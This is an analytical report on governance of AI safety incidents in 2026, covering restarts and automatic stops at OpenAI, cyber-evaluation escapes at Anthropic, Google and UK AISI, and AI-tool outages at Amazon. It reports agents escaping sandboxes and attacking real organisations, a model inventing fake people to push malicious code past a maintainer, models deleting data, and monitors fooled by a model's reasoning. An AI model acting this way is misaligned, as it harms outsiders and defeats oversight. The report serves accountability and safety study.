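OpenAI also promised to settle who makes the larger decisions in a misalignment incident, including pausing or ending an activity, isolating systems, coordinating notices to affected parties and approving restoration. Unlike the coalition's chart, OpenAI's list has restoration as a separate decision, but OpenAI doesn't give the job titles of the people who will decide.

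Three bodies rank above the response teams. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of safety leaders from across the company, recommends which safeguards a model needs under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's rules for the most dangerous capabilities. Company leadership can approve or reject the recommendation. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees these decisions.

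Leadership therefore gives the approval, and it can overrule the advisory group even when the group is right. The board committee is further from commercial pressure than the managers are, but its oversight role doesn't mean that a restart requires its signature, and it can't prevent a restart that it learns about afterwards.

None of the three may have had any formal part in the restart of 7 July. The Preparedness Framework mainly covers deploying models, and it requires safeguards during development only when a model reaches the "Critical" level of capability. On 7 August, a month after the restart, OpenAI decided that Astra, an upcoming model, might have reached that level in cybersecurity. An internal test of an unreleased research model seems to have been too minor for the company's senior safety procedure, and the people with the authority to ask hard questions may never have heard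 of it.

Since then OpenAI has involved them more. According to the technical report, the investigation and repairs went through the company's safety governance processes. In November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out an approach covering the whole life of a model. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on that document, a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. The board committee oversees the decisions at each stage. The Safety Advisory Group may examine them, but this wording doesn't require it to. The reviews take place when a model moves forward, so they may not cover a restart like the one in July, which returned a model to a stage it had already entered.

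### The August pause

OpenAI's restarts became more careful after the break-in. It first paused all research runs in which its leading models could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It restored a more limited way of running code "fairly quickly", then reviewed the remaining workloads one by one to decide which could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and receives scores for its attempts. When OpenAI announced this on 18 August, its largest planned training run and much of the work on Astra were still on hold.

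Reviewing workloads one at a time is a better procedure than the July restart, when the tests resumed once a shared service was working again. A reviewer can more easily refuse one job when doing so doesn't hold up the rest. OpenAI also let safety and alignment work move to the new environments first. But it didn't say how many workloads it refused, and it attributed every decision to "we". Approval can also become routine when there is a long queue of similar requests, each with a research team waiting.

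Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, saw the two-week pause as a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays" to its research. This suggests the pause was more than a gesture, though it doesn't show whether anyone inside the company had wanted a longer one.

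### The September pause

The new arrangements were tested a month later, on 20 September, when an agent in a restricted training environment got a message out to an external chatbot while working on a research question. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged the alert three minutes after that. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours before somebody stopped it by hand (TechSpot, *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, 2026).

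An agent reaching the outside world from a restricted environment should surely trigger the most severe class of alert. If this alert was in that class, the 30-minute rule required a pause about two hours earlier. TechSpot doesn't explain the delay. The person who acknowledged the alert may have assumed that the automatic shutdown had worked, which would be a simple case of automation bias and would suggest that the shutdown needs to confirm to a person that it has succeeded. Or the responders may have known that the run was continuing and either had trouble finding a way to end it or spent the time debating whether to end it.

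OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September until 1 October. This time, during the pause, it published its conditions for resuming. It would first validate its repairs and complete further adversarial testing, in which testers try to break the defences. The model involved would not resume training, whereas in July the research model had gone straight back into testing. OpenAI planned a new training run with additional alignment measures. According to 日本時事新聞, it also added blocks in two independent layers, so that a fault in one alone would not let an agent out.

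Published conditions help accountability because outsiders can later ask whether the company met them. They help less when the company itself decides whether it has. "Validate its fixes" could mean that a separate team spends several days trying to break the fixes, or just that the original fault doesn't recur when the company replays it.

On 28 September, three days before training resumed, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. A safety case, as used in aviation and nuclear power, is a comprehensive argument, supported by evidence, about a system's risks. OpenAI describes cases of that quality as a goal and its guidelines as a first step.

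The guidelines have three parts, covering technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents. Because they include investigations, an unexplained incident becomes a gap in the argument for continuing, whereas previously it could be left to a different team. If someone had needed to write down that argument before 7 July, they would have had to describe what the agents had been doing, and the obvious people to ask were the on-call staff who had found the message board. But the guidelines apply to training, and July's restart was of an evaluation, so a company could follow them fully and still restart a test on someone's assurance.

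A safety case also needs a reviewer who can reject it. Otherwise it is a formality, like the signature on the pharmacy's restart form.

OpenAI published *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which describes the strengthened environment, on 23 October, three weeks after training had resumed. It had used its strongest models to attack the new boundaries, and their findings included escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between isolated tasks. This is much better evidence than three failed connections, because the attacking models had abilities similar to those of the agents the boundaries must contain.

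### The claim of a day's warning

OpenAI claims that if its new monitoring system had been running in July, it would have caught the early activity and paged the security team "more than a day" before the agents breached Hugging Face.

The claim is plausible because the agents often stated their intentions openly in their reasoning, where a monitor could have found them. The September incident also supports it somewhat, because the monitor caught a new event within 15 minutes. But events that the monitor misses may never be noticed, so one success is weak evidence of how often the monitor fails.

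OpenAI used what it learned from the investigation to improve its monitor's recall, the share of misconduct it catches, for the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. If the deployed system includes those improvements, OpenAI tuned it partly on the same incident it claims the system would have caught. A fairer test would use incidents that the monitor's designers had never seen. OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate alongside the claim. A monitor that sent alerts every hour would also have given a day's warning, but the security team would soon have stopped reading them.

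On 25 July, a month before OpenAI made the "more than a day" claim, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called for "radical transparency", according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. He wanted OpenAI to release details of the hack for others to study and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for building cyber defences. If OpenAI released the agents' transcripts and the monitor's alerts, outsiders could check when the alarm would have sounded.

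Security experts have raised a different objection. In *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in September that many of them thought basic controls could have prevented many of the recent incidents. On this view, preventing incidents is better than raising the alarm earlier. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, partly agreed. He told the reporters that models had improved faster than the company expected, and that it could also change things internally.

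The larger problem is that OpenAI had warnings much earlier than a day before the breach. The internal team saw disallowed internet access more than six weeks before it, on-call staff investigated two weeks before, and responders found a full compromise of Artifactory six days before. A page on 9 July would have been one more warning, and its value would have depended on whether the recipient stopped the run. The 30-minute rule makes stopping the run more likely, so the claim is stronger for the monitor and the rule together than for the monitor alone.

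### When the stop is automatic

In November OpenAI introduced a system that automates much of the work of stopping its models. *Control Room* describes a central service that tracks the work models do across the company's research infrastructure and can halt their output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how Control Room works. Monitoring models check a working model's reasoning and actions. Depending on the risk, they either alert someone or pause the job directly by sending its identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the computers running the model check whether the job still has permission, and refuse the request if it doesn't. A pause can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because those computers briefly store recent permissions. OpenAI is trying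 to reduce this delay to zero.

If Control Room breaks down, or somebody switches it off or tampers with it, the system refuses all requests from the jobs it covers until Control Room is working again. It covers all research on OpenAI's leading models, and the company is extending it to other research. The check takes place where the model runs, so it doesn't depend on a researcher remembering to build a stop function into an experiment. A central register should also make it harder to overlook a model like the one that turned up on 29 July.

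The 35 seconds are measured from the order to stop, which makes the figure hard to compare with the delays in OpenAI's earlier incidents.

| Incident or rule | When the clock starts | Time until the stop |
|---|---|---|
| Alert of 27 June | Responders investigate | Nobody ordered a stop |
| Alert of 19 July | Security tool raises the alert | More than 4 hours 45 minutes |
| 30-minute rule | Teams receive the page | 30 minutes, unless they show the alert is false |
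| Incident of 20 September | A person acknowledges the alert | About 2 hours 30 minutes |
| Control Room | A person or monitor orders a stop | Up to 35 seconds |

(On 19 July the alert came at 12:03 UTC, and OpenAI's timeline has an agent taking over part of the test environment at 16:50.)

Control Room would have made the response on 20 September much faster if the responders spent those two and a half hours trying to shut the run down, but it would have saved almost no time if they spent them deciding what to do. It would have made no difference on 27 June, because the staff didn't want to stop.

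Automatic stops are probably unavoidable at OpenAI's scale. According to 日本時事新聞, one of its research projects used 10,000 agents on a mathematical problem. Training also involves huge numbers of actions that nobody checks individually. The same report says that when monitors detect a research model reaching the internet, the system now pages the security team and stops the job without waiting for them. For that kind of event, it largely no longer matters who may order a stop.

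People still choose what counts as severe enough for an automatic stop, and they choose in advance, when no incident is under way and the drawbacks of false alarms are easy to see. They also decide how far a stop should extend, because ending one run is of limited use if agents in other runs have already read its messages. And they decide whether to warn outsiders, as OpenAI did with Hugging Face and JFrog.

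The most important decision left to people is when to start again. When a machine stops the work, the first human decision may be whether to undo the stop, and the person deciding will often want the work to continue. For long sessions, OpenAI has built a monitor that pauses the model and alerts the user, who can resume the work after judging the alarm to be false. That is reasonable for somebody's own coding project, but in a research laboratory it would let the team whose experiment had just been interrupted decide whether to restart it. After a dozen false alarms, the team is likely to approve the next restart quickly.

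### Who signed each restart

OpenAI has not said, by name or role, who let the tests continue on 7 July. Nor has it said who approved resuming workloads one by one after the break-in, or restarting reinforcement learning after the two-week pause in August. For 1 October, TechSpot and 日本時事新聞 give the conditions and dates but do not name an approver. Senior leaders presumably approved ending the two later pauses, since a duty engineer could hardly halt a company's most important training for days or weeks alone, but this is an inference from the size of the decision.

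OpenAI may have good reasons for leaving out names. Staff who expect public blame are less likely to report mistakes, and the on-call responders of 27 June should not be blamed for a failure that began with information others had not given them. Naming a role instead of a person would avoid most of that harm. OpenAI could write, for example, "The head of security approved the restart after reading the following evidence," and readers could then judge whether the right office made the decision. TechSpot mentions a Senate investigation of the July attack. Investigators could request records showing who made the decision, if OpenAI kept any.

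OpenAI has been clearer about who decides whether to publish an incident. Any employee may put forward a case, and the company aims to disclose straightforward ones within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. When staff disagree about disclosure, the Safety Advisory Group decides, according to 日本時事新聞. Fried and Sabin report that an overruled employee can take the matter to senior leadership. Neither account mentions a similar route for an employee who thinks a restart is a mistake.

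## Test failures at Anthropic, Google and the UK AI Security Institute: contractors and outside reviewers

OpenAI ran the tests behind the Hugging Face break-in on its own network, so one company made every decision. In other tests of hacking ability, a lab supplies the model, again without the filters that normally block misuse, and a contractor may supply the test environment. This environment is an imitation network with secret information hidden in it, and the model's task is to break in and find it. If somebody has left the environment connected to the internet, the model can reach real organisations that don't know a test is under way.

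In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed incidents of this kind in tests by the same contractor, Irregular. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a related incident that didn't involve a contractor.

### Anthropic's search of its own tests

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search transcripts from 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests for signs that its Claude models had reached the internet. It began on 23 July, found signs that day and stopped all such tests. By 24 July it had identified three incidents. On 27 July it notified Irregular and the three organisations whose systems Claude had entered, though it had trouble reaching one of them. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, gives these dates and the number of runs.

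It was right to stop before the investigation was complete, and OpenAI had done the opposite on 27 June. The failure to call on the Saturday is harder to defend, because an organisation whose passwords had leaked would probably have wanted to know that day.

The three incidents covered six runs, four of them against the same company. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access. This was false because of a misunderstanding with Irregular. In the most damaging case, an invented company shared its name with a real website, and Claude Opus 4.7 got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful code that 15 outside systems ran. An internal research model broke into a third organisation's systems and stopped when it concluded that the target was real. The first two organisations Anthropic reached had not noticed anything.

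In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, which had also investigated the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic found a set that its search had missed. These runs also had internet access. In one of them, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems, which made a fourth incident. Anthropic disclosed it in September and explained that it had relied on AI agents for the search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to publish quickly. Preparing a full inventory for an outside reviewer had therefore improved the record before METR read any of it.

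### What a clean result means when part of the record is missing

A search can miss an incident because the transcript isn't among those searched, or because the searcher reads it without recognising what it contains. Let $c$ be the chance that an incident's transcript is in the searched part and $s$ the chance that the search recognises it there. The search then finds the incident with probability $cs$. If the odds that an incident exists are even beforehand, the chance that one exists after a clean result is

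$$\frac{1-cs}{2-cs}$$

If a reader sees 90 per cent of the record and overlooks nothing in it, there is still a 9 per cent chance of an undiscovered incident. If the reader also overlooks one incident in five, the chance rises to 22 per cent. More careful reading can lower that figure, but not below 9 per cent.

The calculation assumes the missing records are similar to the rest, which is often too optimistic. Records tend to go missing for a reason. They may come from an older model or from a team that stores its files elsewhere, and either could affect the risk. Anthropic's fourth incident came from an earlier model than the other three.

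Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including those from training runs and tests unrelated to hacking. A simple scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2 per cent. Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

Coverage was far better this time, but the evidence about recognition is weaker. A search that recognised only 70 per cent of such incidents would still find all four about a quarter of the time ($0.7^4 \approx 0.24$), and the people who designed this search already knew what the four looked like. Anthropic could get a better estimate by planting invented incidents in the records and counting how many the search found.

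Using Claude to review Claude also has a known weakness. Anthropic tested some new monitors on the original incidents and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model had repeatedly written in its reasoning that the environment was simulated, and the monitors accepted this. The large search did catch that incident, so it may not have the same weakness.

### Google and Irregular

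Anthropic says that neither it nor Irregular knew about the open connection until Anthropic's review. Irregular says it notified all the relevant labs in late July. Google therefore seems to have learned of its own incidents through other companies: OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's search, Anthropic alerted Irregular, and Irregular alerted Google.

In May, Google's Gemini model entered the systems of three companies during a test. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reported that Irregular ran the test and that, once again, an invented company shared its name with a real one. Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, said her team contacted the affected organisations and worked with Irregular on changes to its testing. Even if Google contacted them the day it learned of the incidents, they had gone about two months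 without a warning.

The public found out on 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* had approached Google. According to Bot Mutiny's *Google Says Gemini Guessed Its Way Into Three Real Companies' Websites* (2026), which summarises other outlets' reporting, Google said it had not disclosed the episode earlier because it did not regard it as an example of "misalignment". Google called it "mistaken identity", and Adkins said the model had acted appropriately because it stopped in all three instances. Raftari's *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026), which compares the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google incidents, cites the *Guardian* for a different reason, that Google had judged the three companies undamaged.

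In Google's defense, it did notify the three companies, which had the most urgent need to know. The other labs heard from Irregular. Publishing more might also have exposed the companies' weak passwords.

Neither of the reported reasons is a good test for disclosure, though. Other organisations that buy or build such tests needed to know that an environment described as offline might not be offline, and the model's motives hardly matter to them. A lab also classifies an incident early, when it knows least. Anthropic too had judged its incidents in July to be mainly operational failures, and it changed its mind within six weeks.

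The claim that Gemini behaved well because it stopped deserves similar caution. Raftari points out that it stopped after getting in. Anthropic's internal research model also stopped, but when Anthropic reran it from various points in its transcript, it kept attacking in most of the reruns. Anthropic now thinks the original stop may have been luck. Google could run the same check on Gemini.

*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular has since said the breaches at all four labs were one issue. If that includes Anthropic's January incident, the problem lasted for months before anyone caught it. The labs announced the breaches separately over seven weeks, which made them look like unrelated escapes.

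### AISI and the maintainer who said no

Between 25 and 28 July, agents that AISI was testing took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* attributes 17 of the actions to Mythos 5 and two, both from a single run, to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. That leaves nine runs in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions, about one in five of the 43 it took part in. The runs weren't fully independent, because one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

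AISI opened the internet connection on purpose so that agents could download tools, and it had the developers' filters switched off. Both are common practice in such tests. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and, by its own account, didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough. Some runs also had a faulty prompt, which led the agent to conclude that the task had no permitted solution. Agents also misbehaved in some correctly configured runs.

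On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team received an alert about unusual data leaving a test machine. The team running the test began checking the agent's activity within minutes, and AISI ended every run within an hour of the alert. But the unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier. The alert came from general network monitoring, because AISI had no monitor on the test itself.

The most serious action was an attempt to get harmful code into a public open-source project. Anyone can propose a change to such a project, and a maintainer reviews it and decides whether to accept it. The agent invented several people to press for approval, but the maintainer refused.

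Most of the conditions for meaningful review were in place, since the maintainer could read the code itself, knew the project and had the authority to say no. The agent targeted the remaining condition, independent information, by making one source look like several. A member of the public also suspected the code and opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI acknowledges that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases. It also can't count the maintainer among its own safeguards, because they had never agreed to take part in a government test and presumably didn't know about it.

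AISI informed GitHub, which hosts the project, before publishing its account, and they worked together to notify the users the agent had contacted. AISI published the account on 4 August, a week after the alert, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

An earlier warning from Anthropic might have helped AISI. By 24 July Anthropic knew that Mythos 5 had harmed outsiders when it reached the internet. The next day AISI's agents, most of which ran on the same model, began acting against real people. Neither organisation mentions a warning in its account, and Anthropic was still working out what had happened. But OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July was already public and could have prompted AISI to check its own tests, as it had prompted Anthropic to do.

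### Duties with and without an owner

| Duty | Anthropic's tests | Google's test | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply the model | Anthropic | Google | Anthropic and OpenAI, among others |
| Supply the environment | Irregular | Irregular | AISI |
| Check the internet connection | No clear owner | No clear owner | AISI, which opened it deliberately |
| Watch the test live | No clear owner | Not public | AISI, but it had no dedicated monitor |
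| Order the stop | Anthropic | Not public | AISI |
| Tell affected organisations | Anthropic | Google | AISI, partly through GitHub |
| Warn other testers | No clear owner | Irregular told the labs | No clear owner |

Anyone inside the environment could have checked the connection in a minute by trying to load a public web page, but each company seems to have relied on its own understanding of the arrangement. A source told Sabin that the labs and Irregular weren't fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so it was unclear how each side expected the tests to run. Anthropic accepts that it and Irregular could both have validated the connection, watched the logs and reviewed transcripts more thoroughly. There was time to do so, since each run involved 10 to 34 hours of active work.

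Anthropic also wrote that it was approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible. This is a good attitude for making repairs, but it doesn't change how duties are divided between Anthropic and Irregular. A later contract has to state who checks the connection, on what day, and who sees the result. In August Anthropic set requirements that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models without the usual safeguards.

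### Testing the case for named owners

Raftari proposes that the lab name an owner for each testing programme and the evaluator name one for the environment. A security lead would validate the containment and be authorised to stop a run. An incident lead would handle notification, evidence and repairs. Before each run, the owners would sign a record of the approved targets, tools, network routes, duration and stop conditions, and independently test the stated boundary. After an incident, testing would resume only when new controls dealt with the cause and a supervised attack had failed to get through.

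Naming an owner at each company would probably not have been enough to prevent the failures at Irregular. Anthropic and Irregular both thought the environment was offline, so each owner could have signed a form describing it that way. The useful part is the independent test of the boundary. Raftari himself insists that someone has to measure a claim of "no internet access".

At AISI, internet access was an approved condition of the test, so measuring the connection would have revealed nothing new. Raftari's expiry date for each authorisation would have helped more, because someone would have had to renew the decision with the latest models in mind, which AISI admits it did too late. In Google's case, an incident lead would have had to decide whom to tell. The proposal also calls for public disclosure within a set time but doesn't specify a deadline.

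Raftari also offers a way to score containment from 0 to 1 in six areas: scope, identity, network, storage, monitoring and response. He suggests taking the lowest score as the overall one:

$$A = \min_i b_i$$

An environment that scored 0.95 in five areas and 0.1 for its network would have a respectable average of 0.81, but its overall score would be 0.1. That fits these cases, where one open connection made the other precautions nearly irrelevant. However, the paper gives no procedure for assigning the scores, and Raftari describes the framework as conceptual and untested.

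His rule for restarts depends on knowing the cause, which is disputed. Constantin treats the failures mainly as a supplier management problem, arguing that the models did what the exercise asked and that the containment was missing. On that view, testing can resume once Irregular closes the connection. Anthropic agrees that proper isolation would have prevented its incidents. But when it edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model still attacked and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. AISI's results also suggest that the model's behavior was part of the cause, since the same model acted against outsiders in AISI's tests without any misconfigured connection.

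Both repairs therefore seem necessary, and different organisations are responsible for them. Irregular told Sabin that it had resolved all known issues on its side "weeks ago". A lab that restarts on this assurance is in the same position as the pharmacy chain with its vendor's filter. The lab itself has to provide the evidence about the model's behaviour. Anthropic built a simulated version of a wrongly configured test, in which Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80 per cent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 per cent of the time. Anthropic is unsure how well these rates carry over to real conditions, but given these results, nobody could honestly sign a statement that the problem is gone.

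The proposal is also unclear about who signs off. Raftari calls for independent review after an incident, but in his more detailed account the responsible team investigates the cause, tests the correction and approves the restart, so it would be judging its own repair. A security lead outside the programme holds the stop authority, and it would make sense to give that person the restart decision too.

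### Who checks a lab's account of itself

Most of what outsiders know about these incidents comes from the organisations that had them, and their accounts can change substantially, as Anthropic's did. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models repeatedly called the real internet a simulation in their reasoning. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said. This time it identified two faults in the models: recklessness and biased reasoning (a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justified continuing).

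In September Anthropic also reported that Opus 4.7 had deleted records at the company it attacked. The July post had mentioned that the model accessed data and extracted credentials, but not that it deleted anything.

Anthropic deserves credit for correcting itself in public, but a reader in August could not have discovered any of this. METR's agreement for the incident investigation covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information with METR. It runs for eight weeks and can be extended if both sides agree. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary, though under the agreement it could refuse an extension.

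Earlier in the year, METR had less material to work with. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assessed part of Anthropic's February risk report, drew on five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark where its conclusions depended on material that readers couldn't see.

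Anthropic went further in October. *An update on independent evaluators* describes employee-like access for six METR staff, whom the company compares to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish.

*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published in November, announced agreements with four organisations: METR; Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour; Transluce, which builds tools for examining AI systems; and Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

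Anthropic's arrangement with METR looks stronger for investigating an incident, because the evidence may lead outside any scope agreed beforehand. OpenAI's arrangement uses four groups with different methods, which are less likely to share a blind spot. In both, the redaction clause will matter most when a finding embarrasses the company. Readers can judge a redaction more easily if the assessor may say that it exists, how long it is and whether it affects the conclusions.

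Companies have reasons for restricting access. METR itself had two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, although METR believes they got no sensitive information. Dependence on one organisation is another worry, because an error in METR's methods could affect nearly every outside account of these events. METR investigated the Hugging Face incident, is investigating Anthropic's, has staff inside both companies, and was discussing a review with AISI.

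The comparison to bank examiners also slightly overstates METR's authority. Bank examiners act for an authority with legal powers over the bank. METR can use its access and publication rights to embarrass a lab, but it can't stop a test or block a restart.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside reviewers also need employees who are willing to talk to them. On 1 October the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact, according to Forlini (2026), *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

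OpenAI says it fired the three researchers after "a thorough investigation" found that they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. The company also said in a statement that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It has not made the specific violations public.

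The three dispute this. Korbak says OpenAI told him, only orally, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, and he replies that talking to METR was his job. Wang says the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and its IT staff never acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. Their joint letter of 8 October adds that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. They also deny leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to *The Information*, a news site.

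OpenAI has a legitimate interest in confidentiality because its incident files contain working attack methods and other companies' data. An employee with good motives can still break a sensible rule, and employment privacy may also limit what OpenAI can say. But OpenAI is asking outsiders to accept the result of an internal investigation without seeing the evidence, and Korbak's and Wang's accounts are detailed enough for it to respond to specific points. Outsiders can't tell from the public evidence whether OpenAI enforced an ordinary policy or punished people for being open with an investigator.

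The effect on other staff doesn't depend entirely on which side is right. An employee deciding how much to tell METR now knows that the previous contact lost his job and says he was told METR was the reason. The letter warned that the dismissals were making colleagues afraid to speak and that OpenAI might use them to end or narrow METR's work. OpenAI didn't end the work, since METR was among the four assessors it announced in November. Whether OpenAI narrowed it depends on the agreed scope and on what employees may tell the assessors. Anthropic's agreement with METR permits staff to share confidential information. A similar written permission would protect OpenAI's employees and make a real breach easier to prove.

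## Amazon's outages: requiring a senior engineer's approval

A lab rarely has to decide whether to restart a model after an incident, and it can take several days to decide, whereas software companies approve changes to their systems all day. Usually a second engineer reviews a change before it reaches production, the live systems that customers use. Coding agents now write many of these changes and can carry out some themselves. After outages at Amazon in December 2025 and March 2026, the *Financial Times* (FT) reported that the company would require senior engineers to approve certain AI-assisted changes, but Amazon says it introduced no such rule.

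### The December interruption

The FT reported the December outage on 20 February 2026. Its four sources said that engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, had let a coding agent called Kiro change a system in mid-December. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. GeekWire reported both the FT's account and Amazon's reply, along with a senior AWS employee's view that such outages were "small but entirely foreseeable", because engineers had let the agent work without human intervention.

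Amazon published a correction saying that the event affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers had enquired about it. The region was in mainland China. Amazon calls the interruption "brief" but doesn't say how long it lasted, so the figure of 13 hours comes from the FT's sources. Tech Brew's *A vibe check for AI coding* (2026) overstated the outage, saying Kiro "took down AWS for 13 hours", although by Amazon's account computing, storage and databases kept running.

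According to The Decoder, Amazon employees told the FT about a second incident, involving the tool Amazon Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, so the disagreement is about where it happened. The date is also uncertain, as The Standard puts both incidents in December, while GeekWire says only that the second happened in "recent months".

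### The March outages

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that Amazon's retail website had four severe incidents in one week in early March 2026. Internal documents obtained by Business Insider and relayed by NDTV describe two of them. On 2 March, the checkout showed wrong delivery times, which led to about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders. The documents list Amazon's assistant Q as one of the causes.

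The outage of 5 March was far bigger. For six hours customers couldn't check out, see prices or open their accounts, and Amazon lost 6.3 million orders. Somebody had deployed a change without going through the formal documentation and approval process. At the time, Amazon attributed the outage to "a software code deployment", according to Fortune (2026).

Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge of the retail site's technology, turned a weekly operations meeting on 10 March into a "deep dive" on the outages. A document prepared for the meeting listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a run of incidents since the third quarter of 2025. Somebody deleted that reference before the meeting. Amazon hasn't explained the deletion, which might have been an attempt to protect its AI products or an ordinary correction of a draft.

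Amazon replied again on 11 March, saying that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon doesn't date the incident, but 2 March is the most likely date because Q reportedly played a role in that day's outage.

### Who answers under each description

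Amazon attributed the December outage to a "misconfigured role". In AWS, a role is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on. The company also called it a coincidence that AI tools were involved, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. The FT's sources agreed that permissions were part of the problem. According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, they said the tools had the same permissions as human workers, but nobody approved the tools' output, as human work would normally require.

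| Description of the December cause | Source | Who would have to answer |
|---|---|---|
| The agent chose to delete the environment | People who spoke to the FT | The team that built Kiro |
| Engineers let it act without intervening | A senior AWS employee | The engineers on the task |
| Its work skipped the usual approval | People who spoke to the FT | Managers who set the rules for agents |
| A role was misconfigured | Amazon | Whoever granted or checked the access |

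All four can be true at once. The outage would not have happened if Kiro had chosen a different repair, if it had lacked permission to delete the environment, or if a competent person had read its plan first.

The main disagreement is over Amazon's claim that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. Amazon is right that the permission would have let anyone with the role delete the environment. But an engineer who knows a system is live will seldom delete it to fix a fault. Brent Ellis, an analyst at the research company Forrester, told Tech Brew that people act with an understanding of the overall environment, while an AI uses whatever it has access to. A role that was safe enough for staff may therefore be unsafe for an agent, so whoever grants it needs to know whether a person or an agent will use it.

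Amazon's account of the wiki incident also spreads responsibility beyond the engineer, although it calls only the engineer's part an error. The engineer followed bad advice, but somebody had left the wiki out of date. Amazon says its systems allowed a "user error to have broader impact than it should have", which is a fault in the systems' design.

Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, accuses Amazon of blaming its engineers to protect a product. He advises companies on their AWS bills, has followed the business for years, and can't recall AWS demanding a newspaper correction over a routine outage. Amazon sells Kiro, which gives it a motive to blame the engineers, but its diagnosis could still be correct. Roda, in *When nobody checks the work*, describes two large failures in November 2026, at Microsoft and the US Federal Aviation Administration, that nobody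 has linked to AI. In both, routine changes got past the existing safeguards.

### The rule that Amazon denies

The FT obtained an email in which Treadwell told staff that the site's availability "has not been good recently". The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reports that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's sign-off for AI-assisted changes. Amazon replied on 11 March, calling reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools "false".

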